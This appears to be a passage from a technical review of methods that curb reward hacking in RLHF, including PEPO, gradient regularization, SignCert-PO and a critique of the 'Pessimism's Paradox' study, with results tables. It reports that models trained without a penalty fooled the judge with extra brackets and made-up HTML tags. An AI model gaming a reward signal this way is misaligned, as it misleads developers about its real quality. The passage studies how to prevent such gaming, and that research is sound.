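PEPO splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a small add-on to the model on each part, using a slightly more conservative DPO loss. To answer a prompt, it weights each possible answer by the lowest probability that any of the resulting policies gives it, after a correction that puts the policies on the same scale. PEPO samples from this combination by drawing an answer from one policy and accepting it with a certain probability. Leaving the correction aside, if that policy gives the answer a probability of 30 per cent and the lowest probability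 from any policy is 3 per cent, the chance of acceptance is 10 per cent. Prompts therefore take longer to answer when the policies give different probabilities. A faster approximation applies the same rule to one token at a time.

In tests with this approximation, DPO's win rate rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and stayed up once the ensemble had two or three members. The comparison below uses each method's best epoch and measures win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

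| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with SFT term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1 | 70.7 | 69.7 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2 | 82.8 | 72.4 |

Standard errors were below 2 points. In two of the models, adding more members made the results worse, because each then had less data.

The theory is much further from practice than the experiments because it covers only a finite table of prompts and answers, and its error bound grows with the number of possible answers, which is enormous for text. PEPO also produces a combination of policies rather than a single set of weights, so it best suits the last stage of training. Like any ensemble, it offers no protection against a mistake that every part of the data favours.

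### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

A cautious developer can also change how online training increases the policy's reward. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that many reward errors are narrow peaks. For example, adding a few brackets to a wrong answer might sharply raise its proxy reward while hardly changing its true quality. A policy on such a peak would lose much of its reward if its weights changed slightly.

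They therefore maximise

average proxy reward − γ · (length of its gradient)²,

which steers training towards flatter regions, with γ setting the strength. To estimate the effect of the penalty, they take a small trial step along the gradient, compute the gradient again on the same answers, and use the difference. In one set-up this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which matters little when generating the answers takes 7.4 seconds.

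The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the training preferences and the final judgements. On GSM8K, a small language model with access to the correct solution judged the answers during training. The researchers tuned the strength of each penalty separately.

| Training | AlpacaFarm win rate, 3B model | GSM8K accuracy, 0.5B model | GSM8K accuracy, 1.5B model |
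|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a penalty, the models learned to confuse the judge by adding extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost nearly all its accuracy. On AlpacaFarm, the gradient penalty beat the KL penalty by less than 2 points for the two smaller models.

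The same work complicates the earlier argument that the reference should be reset only when the reward is trusted. In summarisation tests against a learned reward model, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent, and weakening the KL penalty alone did not achieve the same gain. Ackermann and colleagues observed that if training continues long enough between resets, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's answers. A larger Qwen model did not benefit from resets.

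The theory assumes that answers vary continuously and that similar answers have similar true rewards. This can fail in mathematics, where one wrong digit can ruin an otherwise correct solution. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty could attract a policy to a broad, flat reward error, though they did not see this happen. A general bias towards long answers might be such an error.

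### Trusting only robust signs

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) focuses on the sign of an answer's advantage. In GRPO, the advantage is the answer's score minus the group's average. A small error in the reward model can flip the sign, and training then makes the answer more likely when it should make it less likely, or the reverse.

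Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip the sign:

Δ = size of the advantage / distance of the answer's features from the group average.

It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 0.2, but one lies 0.5 from the group average and the other lies 4 from it. Their values of Δ are 0.4 and 0.05. With ε = 0.1, the first answer keeps 75 per cent of its advantage, while the second's is multiplied by −1, so training makes that answer less likely instead of more. The researchers set ε in each batch so that a chosen share of the advantages change sign, 40 per cent in one test.

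The table gives win rates against human-written reference answers. The uncertainty-weighted ensemble uses the variance rule studied by Coste and colleagues.

| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
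| GRPO variant | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| Behaviour-supported regularisation | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, and its lead was usually larger with smaller models. During training on summaries with Pythia 1B, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's answers stayed at about 60 per cent under SignCert-PO but fell towards chance under ordinary GRPO.

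The ensemble did worse than ordinary GRPO on all four summarisation tests and better on both AlpacaFarm tests. Ono and colleagues built it from three smaller reward models to keep the total size equal, and these may have been less accurate. But the ensemble still did worse for Pythia 1B when its reward models were larger, so the success of ensembles in 2023 does not carry over to every set-up.

Several results, including most of the ensemble's, come from a single run. The researchers also chose every method's settings using the same gold judge that scored the results, which a developer without such a judge could not do. SignCert-PO does not replace the KL penalty, since quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO when β was only 0.001. The method also cannot detect an error that the reward model makes by a wide margin, because the sign is then robustly wrong.

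### Whether a cautious start can backfire

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) challenge pessimism most directly in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained Qwen3-14B with offline DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, then continued training online against the average score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. They used accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward. For each run, they divided the proxy and true rewards by their respective starting values, then subtracted the true reward from the proxy to get the "Goodhart gap". They summed this gap over all the steps where it was positive.

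| β in offline DPO | Accumulated positive gap | Disagreement between reward models | Entropy before online training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 | 0.81–0.82 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 | 0.81–0.82 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 | 0.81–0.82 |

By this measure, reward hacking gets worse as the start gets more conservative. Sahoo and colleagues attribute this to lost diversity. They argue that a high β confines the policy to a narrow range of answers, on which the reward models disagree more, and that online training then exploits the disagreement.

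The evidence for that explanation is weak. Entropy was almost the same in all three starting policies, and the most conservative one gained entropy during online training. The paper argues that a higher β lowers entropy, but the proof in its appendix derives the opposite. The formula for the best policy also suggests that a higher β raises entropy, since it keeps the policy closer to a varied reference.

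The measurement has problems too. The gap was negative for most of training, and in the low-β run it reached about −3 million, probably because of division by a starting value close to zero. The measure adds up only the positive parts, so it ignores these swings. The results table omits final GSM8K accuracy, so it is unclear which policy ended up best at mathematics. The penalty during online training also rose with β, so the runs differed in more than their starting points.

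Three unrepeated runs would fall into this order by chance one time in six. The experiment used one policy model, one task, and reward models trained on general chat but applied to mathematics, so it cannot support a general rule about conservative training. It also tests caution only in the offline phase, because the online phase used the ensemble's average with no penalty for disagreement. The concern about diversity is still reasonable, because Wolf and colleagues found that low entropy stopped policies from recovering when the reward model was retrained each round. A developer who plans to continue training online should therefore check that the offline policy still gives varied answers.

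### Why pessimism offline and optimism online can both be right

Whether to avoid an uncertain answer depends on whether anyone will check it. Suppose a familiar answer has a true reward of 1.0, and the reward model gives an unfamiliar one 1.3. Training selects for answers that the reward model overrates, so suppose the unfamiliar answer's true reward is equally likely to be 2.0 or −0.4. Its average is then 0.8, which is lower than the familiar answer's 1.0.

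If no new label will arrive, the policy should give the familiar answer, which earns a total reward of 100 over 100 uses, against an expected 80 for the unfamiliar answer. If a reliable label follows the first use, the policy should try the unfamiliar answer once and then keep whichever is better. The expected total is then 0.8 from the first use plus 1.5 from each of the other 99, or about 149.

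The SFT term and XPO's exploration bonus are almost the same loss term with opposite signs, since the SFT term makes familiar answers more likely and the bonus makes them less likely. Huang and colleagues note that the optimistic version has a guarantee without the convexity condition that is required for the pessimistic version.

Online training against a fixed reward model should be treated like offline training, because it adds no new human judgements. When people do label new answers, a developer can send them the answers whose rewards are most uncertain and train the policy on a conservative score until the labels come back.
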